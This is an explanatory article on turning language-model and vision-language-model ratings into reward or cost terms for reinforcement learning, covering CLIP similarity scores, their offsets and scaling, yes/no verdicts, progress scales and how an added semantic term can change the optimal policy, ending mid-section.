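# Language-model and vision-language feedback as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, and how a semantic term can change what a controller optimises

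## Rewards, costs and models that judge behaviour

Reinforcement learning gives an agent, such as a program or a robot, a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. In most systems, a programmer writes the rule that calculates the reward. Since about 2022, researchers have also obtained rewards from large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and from vision-language models (VLMs), which process images and text together. A person describes the wanted behaviour in a sentence, the model rates how well the agent's behaviour fits that description, and code converts the rating into a reward. The rating may make up the whole reward or be added to a term that already defines a task. Adding it can change which behaviour earns the most reward, even when all the code runs without errors.

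### A robot and a door

In a simple example, a robot stands in a corridor, three steps from a door. The state is the robot's position, and its actions are to step forward, step back or pause. It receives a reward of +1 on the step that reaches the door, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. This +1 is the task reward, the reward that defines the intended task. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the state, which allows the choice to be random.

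The agent maximises the return, the discounted sum of rewards over the episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to the door collects its +1 with the third action, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. If it begins with a step back, it needs five actions and its return is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. A robot that pauses forever earns 0. Walking straight is the best policy because γ reduces the value of later rewards, even though the +1 does not depend on speed.

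Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a similar corridor of three cells with +1 at one end. At γ = 1 every action in every cell has the same value, because the agent can always reach the goal later. At γ = 0 only the action that enters the goal has any value, so the agent gets no guidance in cells further away. A γ between 0 and 1 favours the shortest path, sometimes by very little. In another of Murphy's examples, γ is 0.99 and is applied once per step, so a goal 15 steps away is worth 0.86 and a goal 17 steps away is worth 0.84. A small number added to the reward at each step can outweigh that difference.

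Murphy notes that control engineers call the agent the controller and the environment the plant, and use costs in place of rewards. A cost is a number to minimise, and negating the reward function turns it into a cost function, according to *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). For the door robot, the cost at each step might be the remaining distance to the door.

A planner is a controller that predicts where different action sequences would lead, adds up the predicted costs of each, and picks the sequence with the lowest total. In model predictive control, the planner carries out only the first action of that sequence, observes the new state and plans again. A learning agent gets its policy from many trials and may then act without planning ahead. Either can use a rating from a VLM, but because returns are maximised and costs are minimised, a rating that is higher for better behaviour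 must be reversed before it is used as a cost.

### What the models take in and put out

*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as computing a probability distribution over sequences of words. The model takes text as input and produces text as output. Either the answer itself, such as "yes" or "7 out of 10", or the probability that the model assigned to a particular answer can serve as a rating. Many VLMs work the same way but also accept pictures.

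Other VLMs write no text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a sentence, and training moves the lists of matching images and sentences close together. Such a list is an embedding. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For an image embedding a and a sentence embedding b:

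cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

In two dimensions, an image at (3, 4) and a sentence at (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a sentence at (−4, 3) has a similarity of 0 with the same image. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

None of these outputs is yet fit to train on. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the score of an off-the-shelf model as a semantic prior, not a calibrated measure of progress, and find that such scores often need normalising or thresholding first. According to *Large Reward Models* (2026), a reward for a robot that learns while it operates must also depend on the state, carry information about change over time, convert easily to a single number and arrive fast enough for the control loop.

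### Why people want rewards from words

Writing a reward function by hand requires a formula for the desired behaviour, and many behaviours have no obvious one. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a negotiating agent that should be "versatile". Even when designers find a formula, the agent may raise the reward used in training without achieving the intended outcome, which is called reward hacking. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for contact with the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that designing a reward function that performs well on complex tasks usually takes a great deal of manual trial and error.

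A reward as simple as the robot's +1 is easy to write, but nearly every action earns 0, so the agent has little to learn from. Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) describe this problem in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a standard algorithm on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must get past ladders, a rope and a skull to reach the key that earns the first points. After 72 hours and more than 200 million frames, the algorithm consistently scored 0.

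People can also label examples of good and bad behaviour, and a network can learn a reward function from the labels. Kwon and colleagues object that this requires a lot of data, which is expensive to collect and must be collected again for a new user with different aims. Writing a sentence takes less work, and Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that people with no technical training can do it.

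The model's rating is still a proxy reward, used in training in place of the outcome people want, so the risk of reward hacking remains. The ratings can also be poor. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes reward functions from such models as often very noisy and badly aligned with the intended reward. *RoboReward* (2026) tested VLMs and found them far weaker at rewarding robot behaviour than at judging text or images.

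Researchers were using language to define rewards before large pretrained models made it easy. In 2017 Kaplan and colleagues gave an Atari agent a list of English instructions, such as "Climb down the ladder", and a small reward for completing each one. It scored 3,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,500 for the best agent then posted on OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. To detect when an instruction was complete, they had to train a network on 15,000 frames of that game. Two years later Goyal and colleagues gathered 6,870 descriptions of game clips from crowdworkers and trained a network to predict whether a player's actions matched a sentence. In 2022 the MineDojo project fine-tuned CLIP on videos of the game Minecraft and rewarded agents for matching a phrase such as "collect wood". According to *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward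 Modeling* (2025), fine-tuning large models this way takes substantial resources, so researchers turned to using pretrained VLMs without fine-tuning, or prompted large ones for preferences and ratings. Kwon and colleagues prompted GPT-3, a text-only model, for verdicts on whole episodes. By 2026 researchers were again training specialised models. *Large Reward Models* adapts general VLMs to output a reward for each frame.

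### From behaviour to optimiser

A rating passes through the same stages on its way into training, whichever model supplies it. The table uses invented figures to trace one rating for the door robot, which now works in a busy building whose owner wants it to give way to people.

| Stage | In the door example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The robot pauses two steps from the door while someone walks through |
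| Description or image | A camera frame, or a line of text that a program writes from the robot's log |
| Model output | A comparison of the frame with "a robot waiting politely", or the answer "yes" |
| Number | 0.27 for the comparison, or 1 for the "yes" |
| Sign and scale | 0.27 − 0.20 = 0.07, with a minus sign in front if the number goes into a cost |
| Combined objective | The task reward plus a weight times 0.07 |
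| Optimiser | A learning algorithm that maximises the return, or a planner that minimises the summed cost |

The number that comes from the model, 0.27 here, is the semantic score. After conversion it is the semantic term, the quantity that enters the reward or cost. The constant −0.20 is an offset, which the designer adds at every step. With f for the semantic term and λ for its weight, the reward at step t is

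rₜ = rₜ(task) + λfₜ

Goyal and colleagues combine their game reward and language reward in this form. Because the return is a discounted sum of rewards, a policy's combined return is G + λF, where G is the return from the task reward and F is the discounted sum of the semantic terms. The optimiser uses only this total, not G and F separately.

The central question is when the combined objective still has the same best policy as the task reward. For the robot in the corridor, walking straight beats the route with a step back by 0.81 − 0.656 = 0.154. Suppose λ is 1 and the longer route collects 0.2 more from the semantic term, perhaps because the extra frames resemble the description. The longer route's total is then higher by 0.046, so the best policy is to step back first. The training curve would look healthy because the combined return rises. Even if the VLM rates every frame sensibly,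 the objective can favour the wrong behaviour because the conversion reversed the sign or the designer set the weight too high.

### Terms that define a goal and terms that guide learning

Sometimes the user wants an added reward term to change the best policy. The building's owner wants the robot to reach the door and to be polite, which means waiting for people and arriving later than the task reward alone would favour. A politeness term that left the best policy unchanged would not produce this behaviour.

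Kwon and colleagues used a language model to reward an agent playing the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Refusal leaves both with nothing, so an agent that maximises its own money should accept any positive offer. The study modelled users with other preferences, such as refusing any share below 30 per cent, or below 60. The prompts conveyed these preferences to the language model through examples, and the agent received no other reward. The resulting agent refused offers that it should have accepted if money were all that mattered.

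Other terms are there only to make learning faster. Goyal and colleagues set 15 tasks in Montezuma's Revenge, each with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and added a language reward in potential-based form, which provably leaves the best policies unchanged. After 500,000 steps, the agents with the language reward had completed 1,529 episodes on average, compared with 903 without it. Learning was significantly faster in 11 tasks and slower in one.

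An earlier experiment by Kaplan and colleagues added rewards without a guarantee that the best policy would stay the same. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, they paid the agent extra for keeping the paddle under the ball, and in a further version also penalised each lost life. The rule was hand-coded, with no language model involved, but it guided the agent as a semantic term would. With both additions the agent passed 120 points after 12,000 iterations, more than three times the ordinary agent's score at that stage. By 36,000 iterations the agents with and without the extra reward were level, and after 100,000 the one with it was worse. Kaplan and colleagues attributed this partly to the advice itself, which is less useful once the ball moves faster than the paddle can. The bonus stayed in the objective long after it had stopped helping, but a late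 decline in one game does not prove that it changed the best policy, since learning algorithms often fall short of the best policy anyway.

Cao and colleagues make a related distinction between language-conditional learning, where language is part of the problem, as when an agent must follow an instruction, and language-assisted learning, where language only helps the agent learn. They also warn that shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps, can bias an agent towards worse policies. The formula r + λf is the same whether the term f is part of the task or only an aid to learning, so the designer has to state separately which is intended.

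How to choose λ also depends on that intention. Goyal and colleagues selected the weight for each task by checking which setting led to the fastest learning on the other 14 tasks, which is a reasonable test for a term that does not change the best policy. Learning speed is the wrong criterion for the polite robot, because there λ determines how the robot trades delay against courtesy. Somebody has to decide how much later the robot may arrive to let one more person through.

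## Scores from comparing an image with a sentence

CLIP scores how well an image matches a sentence as a single number, the cosine similarity between their embeddings, so it can supply a reward with very little extra code. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used that number as the whole reward in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, describing the task only with the prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling".

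### The CLIP reward step by step

CLIP embeds the prompt once, before training starts. After each action the simulator renders the new state s as an image, CLIP embeds the image, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

R(s) = cos(image embedding of s, text embedding of the prompt)

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the return. This set-up has no task reward, so there is no weight λ to choose. Each image shows a single moment, which suits goals visible in one frame, such as a pose. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that video models could extend the method to other kinds of task.

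Researchers still use the raw score. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a study of autonomous driving, gives cosine similarity as the usual definition of a VLM reward. One baseline in *VLM-AR3L* (2026) is an agent that receives the raw similarity at every step.

### How large the raw scores are

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP's scores for images and sentences fill only a small part of that range. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses CLIP similarity to measure how well a caption fits an image, found no negative values in four collections of images and captions. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) quotes *CLIPScore*'s finding that values generally run from roughly 0 to 0.4, and adds that studies reporting the unscaled similarity get values around 0.3. *CLIPScore* multiplies the similarity by 2.5 to stretch the scores over roughly 0 to 1. This factor applies only to the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP.

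The geometry of the embeddings explains the narrow band. *Mind the Gap* (2022) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate narrow cones. If all image embeddings point in roughly one direction and all text embeddings in another, the angle between an image and a sentence varies little between pairs. *ReCAST* (2026) also attributes the narrow positive band to these cones.

A score of this kind is mostly a constant. Suppose a frame with no sign of kneeling scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 0.30. Rocamonde and colleagues used humanoid episodes of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, so a reward of 1 at every step would give a return of about 19.9. A policy that never kneels would then earn 0.25 × 19.9 ≈ 5.0, and one that always kneels perfectly would earn about 6.0. The constant doesn't change which policy is best here, because every episode has the same length and the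 constant therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return.

The sign of the reward matters when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. In CartPole, a standard test in which a cart must keep a pole upright, the episode normally ends when the pole falls. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this rule because under it any positive reward would teach the agent to balance the pole. A high success rate would then have been no evidence that CLIP's scores work as a reward.

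The size and even the sign of the constant vary between models and data. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) measured an average image–text similarity close to zero on MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored a successful run of a robot arm with LIV and FuRL, two methods that adapt such models to robotics, and both gave negative values throughout. An offset chosen for one model, like the −0.20 in the door robot's example, can therefore be badly wrong for another.

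Scores vary even more when the dot product is not divided by the lengths of the embeddings, as in RoboCLIP, which scores whole videos. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) found that RoboCLIP's rewards differed by up to three orders of magnitude between successful videos of the same task. To make the scores usable, the study rescaled them so that the 5th and 95th percentiles from three demonstrations per task became 0 and 1, then clipped anything outside that range.

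### Goal-baseline regularisation

A raw similarity also responds to features that have nothing to do with the task, such as the floor or the lighting. Rocamonde and colleagues proposed a correction that uses a second sentence, the baseline, to describe the scene without the goal. For the kneeling task the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the current image, each scaled to length 1. The corrected reward is

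R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

Here proj(s) is the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine similarity, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2(s · g) for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 the projection removes every component of s at right angles to the line, leaving only the image's position along it. If 0 marks the baseline and 1 the goal, that position is

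t = ½ + (s · g − s · b) / ‖g − b‖²

The two similarities affect t only through their difference, so a background that raises both by the same amount doesn't change t. The table shows this for three invented frames, assuming the two sentences have a similarity of 0.9.

| Frame | Similarity to goal | Similarity to baseline | Reward at α = 0 | Reward at α = 0.5 | Reward at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
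| Kneeling, plain background | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.806 | 0.984 |
| Standing, plain background | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.794 | 0.975 |
| Standing, realistic background | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.804 | 0.975 |

The raw score ranks a standing robot first, while both corrected scores rank the kneeling one first. But in this example the correction also raises the constant part of the reward from about 0.25 to almost 1, and shrinks the gap between kneeling and standing on a plain background from 0.02 to 0.009. Changing α therefore means choosing the offset and the weight again.

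The line from b to g may also leave out something that matters for the task, so Rocamonde and colleagues left α adjustable. In their tests, most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

### What the humanoid learned

The first trials used CartPole and MountainCar, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. Agents solved CartPole every time for most values of α. In MountainCar, they failed with the standard graphics, a plain line drawing, but succeeded when the hill and car had realistic textures. With the line drawing, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was too irregular along the way for agents to learn from.

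The main experiment used eight prompts for the humanoid, with α = 0. Each prompt was the first wording the researchers tried. After 10 million steps of training, one author watched 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for putting hands on hips, and 0% for crossing the arms and for standing on one leg.

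These rates come from the best of four training runs, chosen by CLIP reward, so they show what the method can achieve but not how reliably. Rocamonde and colleagues call their evaluation very basic and possibly biased. They suspect that crossed arms and hands on hips look too similar to plain standing for CLIP to distinguish them from it, and that the simulated robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. The robot still failed all three tasks with goal-baseline regularisation.

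The simulation's appearance strongly affected the robot's success rate. With the original textures and camera, the robot succeeded at kneeling in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. The robot's body and the meaning of "kneeling" did not change, so the difference came entirely from the images CLIP received.

Agents trained with the largest of four CLIP models, ViT-bigG-14, knelt successfully in 100% of episodes, while those trained with the other three never did. The agreement between CLIP's scores and human labels, measured by EPIC distance, improved smoothly with model size, so it did not indicate at what size the success rate would jump from 0 to 100%. The comparison covers one task and two training runs per model.

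### Other ways to turn similarity into a reward

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared the image with several sentences at once: the goal and a set of alternatives drawn from other tasks in the same environment. A softmax function converts the similarities c₁, c₂, … into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(goal) = exp(c_goal / τ) / Σ exp(cᵢ / τ)

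The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the probability. With similarities of 0.27 for the goal and 0.25 and 0.24 for two alternatives, the goal's probability is 0.84 at τ = 0.01 but only 0.39 at τ = 0.1. Adding the same constant to all three similarities doesn't change the probability, because the constant cancels in the fraction. If the probability exceeds a threshold β, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it receives 0.

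This conversion removes the constant part completely, but it also discards all information about partial progress. The reward is sparse again, like the door robot's +1, and CLIP's output determines when the agent receives it. Agents trained this way learned to find and lift objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an Android device. The true success rate rose along with the CLIP reward but stayed below it. The prompt "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", which describes the finished state, worked better than "Open [TASK]", perhaps because image captions are rarely phrased as commands.

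Driving is harder to describe in one sentence, since no single picture shows "safe driving". *VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a positive goal, "the road is clear with no car accidents", and a negative one, "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The semantic score is half the image's similarity to the positive goal minus half its similarity to the negative one. The code clips this difference to between −0.03 and 0, then rescales it to between 0 and 1. For example, an image with similarities of 0.20 and 0.22 has a difference of −0.01 and a rescaled score of 0.67. An image gets the maximum score if it is at least as similar to the positive goal as to the negative one.

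This score affects the reward through a target speed, which is the score multiplied by the maximum speed. A speed term measures how close the car's actual speed is to that target. The code multiplies this term by three factors, for the car's position in the lane, its angle to the road and its stability, then weights the product and adds it to the task reward. When a frame resembles a collision and the score falls to 0, the target speed is also 0, and a stationary car gets the highest value for the speed term.

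In CARLA, a driving simulator, the resulting agent averaged 17.4 km/h by the end of training and succeeded on 93% of test routes. Agents that Huang and colleagues trained on similarity scores alone, including versions of the Rocamonde and Baumli methods, averaged less than 0.5 km/h and completed no test routes. One of these methods, LORD, sets the reward to 1 minus the image's similarity to a sentence about a collision, so a small positive similarity score becomes a large positive reward at every step. With an added reward for speed, the LORD agent drove at 18.1 km/h but collided in 92% of training episodes.

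Huang and colleagues conclude that similarity to a sentence is too crude to guide driving. The episode rules may have contributed to this result, because a collision ended the episode and cut off further positive rewards. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the paired sentences, because only the full method combined them with the extra information about the vehicle.

In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added the similarity score to a task reward and tried to correct the score during training. They call VLM scores "fuzzy" because they capture the rough meaning of a scene but get details wrong. In one example, a robot arm had to open a door by its handle. An agent trained on the VLM reward alone moved the gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without ever touching the handle.

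FuRL attaches two small networks to a frozen VLM, one for images and one for text, and trains them with a ranking loss. The loss teaches the networks to score frames from successful attempts above frames from failed ones, and later frames of a successful attempt above earlier ones, by a margin in both cases. Until the first success, the method ranks frames by their similarity to a picture of the goal. A second agent, trained only on the task reward, takes turns controlling the robot, which helps when misleading scores have left the first agent stuck.

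The tests covered ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard benchmark, with a task reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The average success rates show that a dense semantic term can make learning worse:

| Reward used in training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 37% |
| Similarity only | 0% |
| Task reward + 0.05 × uncorrected LIV similarity | 28% |
| The same, with a second agent taking turns | 54% |
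| Full FuRL | 76% |

The uncorrected term raised success at reaching for a target from 60% to 80% but lowered success at door opening from 50% to 0%. With ordinary CLIP in place of LIV, average success was 38%, almost the same as with no semantic term. Weights above 0.05 generally did worse in the two tasks where Fu and colleagues varied the weight. Similarity alone failed completely here but not in the humanoid experiments, probably because a pose fills the picture, while opening a drawer depends on a small point of contact.

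These methods all start from a cosine, but they pay the agent very different amounts:

| Method | Semantic payment at each step | Possible range | Usual sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocamonde and colleagues, α = 0 | Similarity to the goal | −1 to 1 | Positive with CLIP |
| Rocamonde and colleagues, α > 0 | Corrected similarity | −1 to 1 | Positive, near 1 for large α |
| Baumli and colleagues | 1 on passing the threshold, which ends the episode; 0 before that | 0 or 1 | Zero until the end |
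| Huang and colleagues | Weight ρ × speed and vehicle factors | 0 to ρ | Zero or positive |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.05 × learned similarity | −0.05 to 0.05 | Depends on the model and training |

### Scores trained to follow progress

By 2025 there were several ways to fine-tune a VLM so that its score rises as a task nears completion, but their results were hard to compare because they used different data and base models. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP2 with each of six objectives on the same 132 expert demonstrations from Meta-World, then tested it on three held-out tasks.

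In the first test, the model received pairs of moments from random and mediocre attempts and had to pick the one with the higher true reward. Guessing would give 50%. SigLIP2 without fine-tuning got 46.9%, the LIV objective 52.1% and R3M, an objective based on the order of frames, 66.4%. The best result, 68.9%, came from the simplest method, a triplet loss:

loss = max(0, earlier frame's similarity − later frame's similarity + 0.3)

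If the earlier frame scores 0.24 and the later one 0.21, the loss is 0.33. The loss reaches zero only when the later frame scores at least 0.3 higher, so training spreads the scores beyond their narrow range. FuRL's comparison of earlier and later frames works the same way.

The second test measured whether scores rose during expert demonstrations, on a scale from −100 (always falling) to 100 (always rising). The model tuned with the triplet loss averaged 63, and the untuned model averaged −18. For button pressing seen from one of the cameras, the untuned model scored −73, so an agent maximising that reward would earn more by moving away from success. All the objectives tracked progress poorly in door opening, the task on which the uncorrected term had also failed in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Roy and colleagues did not train any agents with these scores, so the ranking of objectives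 might change once an optimiser exploits errors in the scores.

Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, avoided fine-tuning altogether. Their score rewards similarity to the goal and penalises similarity to the first image of the episode, s₀:

Φ(s) = 0.7 × cos(image, goal text) − 0.3 × cos(image, first image)

At the start the image is identical to s₀, so the second cosine is 1. If the first is 0.25, then Φ = 0.175 − 0.3 = −0.125, and it rises as the scene changes. The reward uses either Φ itself or its change since the last step. Using Φ itself would give the agent a reward of −0.125 for every step spent at the start, while using the change in Φ would give it 0 there.

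The CLIP score rose clearly with progress in 13 of 18 pairs of images from successful runs. When a VLM wrote a caption for each image instead, the figure was 12 at best. A difference of one pair is too small to favour either method, but CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per image and captioning took about 2 seconds. Fine work was difficult for CLIP. In one task, the peg the robot had to insert was only about 7 pixels wide in the image CLIP received. Adding Reward-Zero to a hand-written reward helped a four-legged robot learn to walk to a target faster and more reliably.

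The method also adds a bonus near completion, using a smooth switch centred on Φ = 0.7. That threshold looks unreachable. If CLIP's similarity to the goal stays below 0.4, as *CLIPScore* found with the same version of CLIP, and the similarity between the two images is not negative, then Φ cannot exceed 0.28, where the switch is only 1.5% on. The program would still run normally, but the bonus would have almost no effect. The bonus also depends on the current state at every step, so the reward is not potential-based shaping and lacks its guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

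MARVL tackles the constant part directly. Zhou and colleagues warn that irrelevant actions often get small but consistent positive scores, which an agent can collect without making progress. Their method splits a task into stages, each with its own sentence and goal image. It keeps the part of each embedding that lies along the direction from start to goal and shrinks the rest, much as goal-baseline regularisation does. The resulting similarity then passes through a gate:

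reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(similarity − θ)))

The threshold θ is a chosen quantile of the scores from the first 10,000 steps, so it adapts to whatever constant the model produces, positive or negative. The gate outputs a reward between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a similarity exactly at the threshold. The steepness κ determines how quickly the reward falls below that point. For a similarity 0.02 under the threshold, the reward is 0.12 if κ is 100 but 0.45 if κ is 10, so a gate with a small κ would bring back the steady reward that it was meant to remove.

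On eight Meta-World tasks, agents trained with MARVL learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained with FuRL or LIV. The MARVL agents also beat agents trained with the benchmark's hand-written rewards at pushing an object and opening a door. Part of the advantage comes from fine-tuning CLIP on 500 images of the benchmark from several angles, since performance fell without it. Removing the projection or the stages slowed learning but left the final success rate unchanged. When Zhou and colleagues removed only the gate and used the raw scores as rewards, agents took longer to learn to open the door, and performance on the button task collapsed during training.

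## Scores from asking a model for a verdict, a progress estimate or a comparison

To judge the robot at the door, a designer could ask a model that answers in text for a verdict ("Did the robot wait politely?"), a progress estimate ("How far has it got, from 1 to 5?") or a comparison ("Which of these two frames is closer to the goal?"). Each kind of answer needs different code to turn it into a reward, and the resulting numbers have different ranges. The answers in this table are invented.

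| Question | Model output | Number the code passes on | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Yes" | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Verdict, read as a probability | "Yes" with probability 0.83 | 0.83, or its logarithm, −0.19 | 0 to 1, or 0 and below |
| Progress estimate | "4" | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Comparison | "The second frame" | A fitted score such as 1.3 | Any number |

All four rows could describe equally good behaviour, but a robot that received these numbers as rewards would gain 4 per step in one case and lose 0.19 per step in another.

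### Verdicts on whole episodes

Kwon and colleagues, whose agents learned to refuse unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game, also had GPT-3 judge negotiations. In both tasks, the standard prompt had four parts:

1. a description of the task
2. the user's objective, given as examples or as a description
3. the outcome of the episode, which a program writes out from the agent's states and actions
4. a question asking whether this outcome satisfies the objective

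A second program, the parser, searches the answer for "Yes" or "No" and returns a reward of 1 or 0. In the rare cases where GPT-3 gave neither answer, training skipped the episode. The researchers wrote both programs by hand for each task, and a mistake in either can change the reward even if the model's answer is correct. For example, a careless parser that looks for the letters "no" will also find them in "know".

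In the Ultimatum Game, GPT-3's prompt contained ten example offers, with a "yes" or "no" for each response, but not the user's rule. GPT-3 labelled new cases about as accurately as a small network trained on the same ten examples. With only one example, GPT-3 stayed accurate if a short explanation followed it, while the network, which could not take text as input, became less accurate. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points on average, and the trained agents' accuracy fell by about 29.

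The second experiment used matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose between two actions. This time the researchers listed the game's four possible outcomes in the prompt and asked GPT-3 which ones met a well-known standard, such as the greatest total welfare or equal rewards. The prompt contained no examples or episode outcome, and the researchers interpreted the answers by hand. GPT-3 was less accurate on most standards when they shuffled which payoffs went with which actions. They suspect that its training data included the usual versions of these games.

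In the third task, an agent called Alice bargained with a partner, Bob, over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps. Alice was meant to bargain in a particular style, such as "stubborn" or "versatile". The prompt illustrated this style with three example negotiations, each with a verdict and an explanation. The table gives the average accuracy in each task.

| Task | GPT-3's labels | Agents trained on GPT-3's labels | Agents trained on baseline labels | Agents trained on the true reward |
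|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

The baseline labels came from a network trained on the same examples or, in the matrix games, from GPT-3 without the objective in its prompt. GPT-3 outperformed the baseline by 23, 34 and 47 percentage points, which averages to the 35% gain Kwon and colleagues report.

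The accuracy of the labels sometimes differed from that of the agents trained on them. In the matrix games the agents were more accurate, because several outcomes can meet a standard and an agent needs to find only one of them. The reverse happened with the "versatile" negotiating style, where the baseline network answered "no" 96% of the time. Its labels were correct about as often as GPT-3's, because about 70% of the negotiations were not versatile. But they made the reward almost always 0, and the baseline agents learned the style much less well than GPT-3's.

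Changing the prompt also affected the labels. For the "stubborn" style, GPT-3 labelled 97% of negotiations correctly with the original prompt, 91% when a synonym replaced "stubborn", 93% with different example negotiations and 79% with different explanations or none. GPT-3 is several generations old, and newer models may depend less on the explanations. In a user study, ten people each chose a style, explained three examples of it and then rated the resulting agents. On a scale of 1 to 5, agents trained for the chosen style averaged 3.72, compared with 1.56 for agents trained for the opposite style.

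A reward of 0 or 1 for the whole episode gives no credit for coming close. Kwon and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using the probabilities the model assigns to words.

### Reading the probability of "yes"

A language model may write "yes" whether the probability of that word is 0.95 or 0.51, and a parser turns both answers into 1. Code that reads the probability directly can distinguish the two cases, or can accept a "yes" only when its probability exceeds a threshold higher than 0.5.

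Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, used a stricter threshold to select training data for a robot arm. Their system practises tasks such as stacking blocks and scooping snacks in a learned simulator that generates video of imagined attempts. A VLM with 4 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on real attempts, receives 16 frames of each attempt and a question asking whether the robot completed the instruction. The verdict is

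R = 1 if P("yes") > 0.8, and 0 otherwise

The researchers chose this rule because the model's direct answers were too optimistic. They labelled 40 attempts by hand and compared them with those answers:

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 15 | 7 |
| Robot failed | 8 | 10 |

The direct answers were right in 25 of 40 cases. The model accepted 23 attempts, but 8 of them, about a third, were failures. With the threshold of 0.8, false successes fell substantially.

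A stricter threshold cannot recover missed successes. Any attempt with a "yes" probability above 0.8 would also get a "yes" as a direct answer, so the new rule can only change a "yes" to a "no". The 7 missed successes remain, and the rule may add more. These do little harm in VLAW, because the robot learns by imitating accepted attempts and the simulator can always generate more. A false success is more harmful because it gives the robot a failed attempt to imitate.

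The robot's average success rate over five kinds of task rose from 46% to 87% after two rounds. A robot that imitated only its real successes reached 75%. In further tests, Guo and colleagues varied the amount and source of the training data but not the threshold, so how much the threshold contributed to the improvement is unknown. A "yes" probability of 0.8 can also mean different things in other systems, because it depends on the model's training and the wording of the question, and it need not mean that four in five such attempts succeed.

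### Progress on a five-point scale

A progress estimate gives partial credit. Before building a benchmark, *RoboReward* compared three types of reward in three simulated robot tasks. The researchers fine-tuned a VLM to predict either success or failure, a continuous measure of progress, or progress in five levels, and then used its predictions to train robots. Both kinds of progress reward worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the success-or-failure predictions did much worse. The five levels were also easier for people to label consistently than a continuous scale, so the benchmark uses them:

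| Score | State at the end of the episode |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but major requirements unmet |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | All requirements met |

The benchmark contains 2,831 videos of real robots of 14 types, and a person checked every score. Most public robot videos show successes, so the researchers made extra failures from them. They either cut a video short or kept it and changed the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot would fail at "clean the pot". Training without these artificial failures raised the average error of the smaller RoboReward model, which has 4 billion parameters, from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

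The comparison covered 22 models, two of them trained for the study. The measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the correct one.

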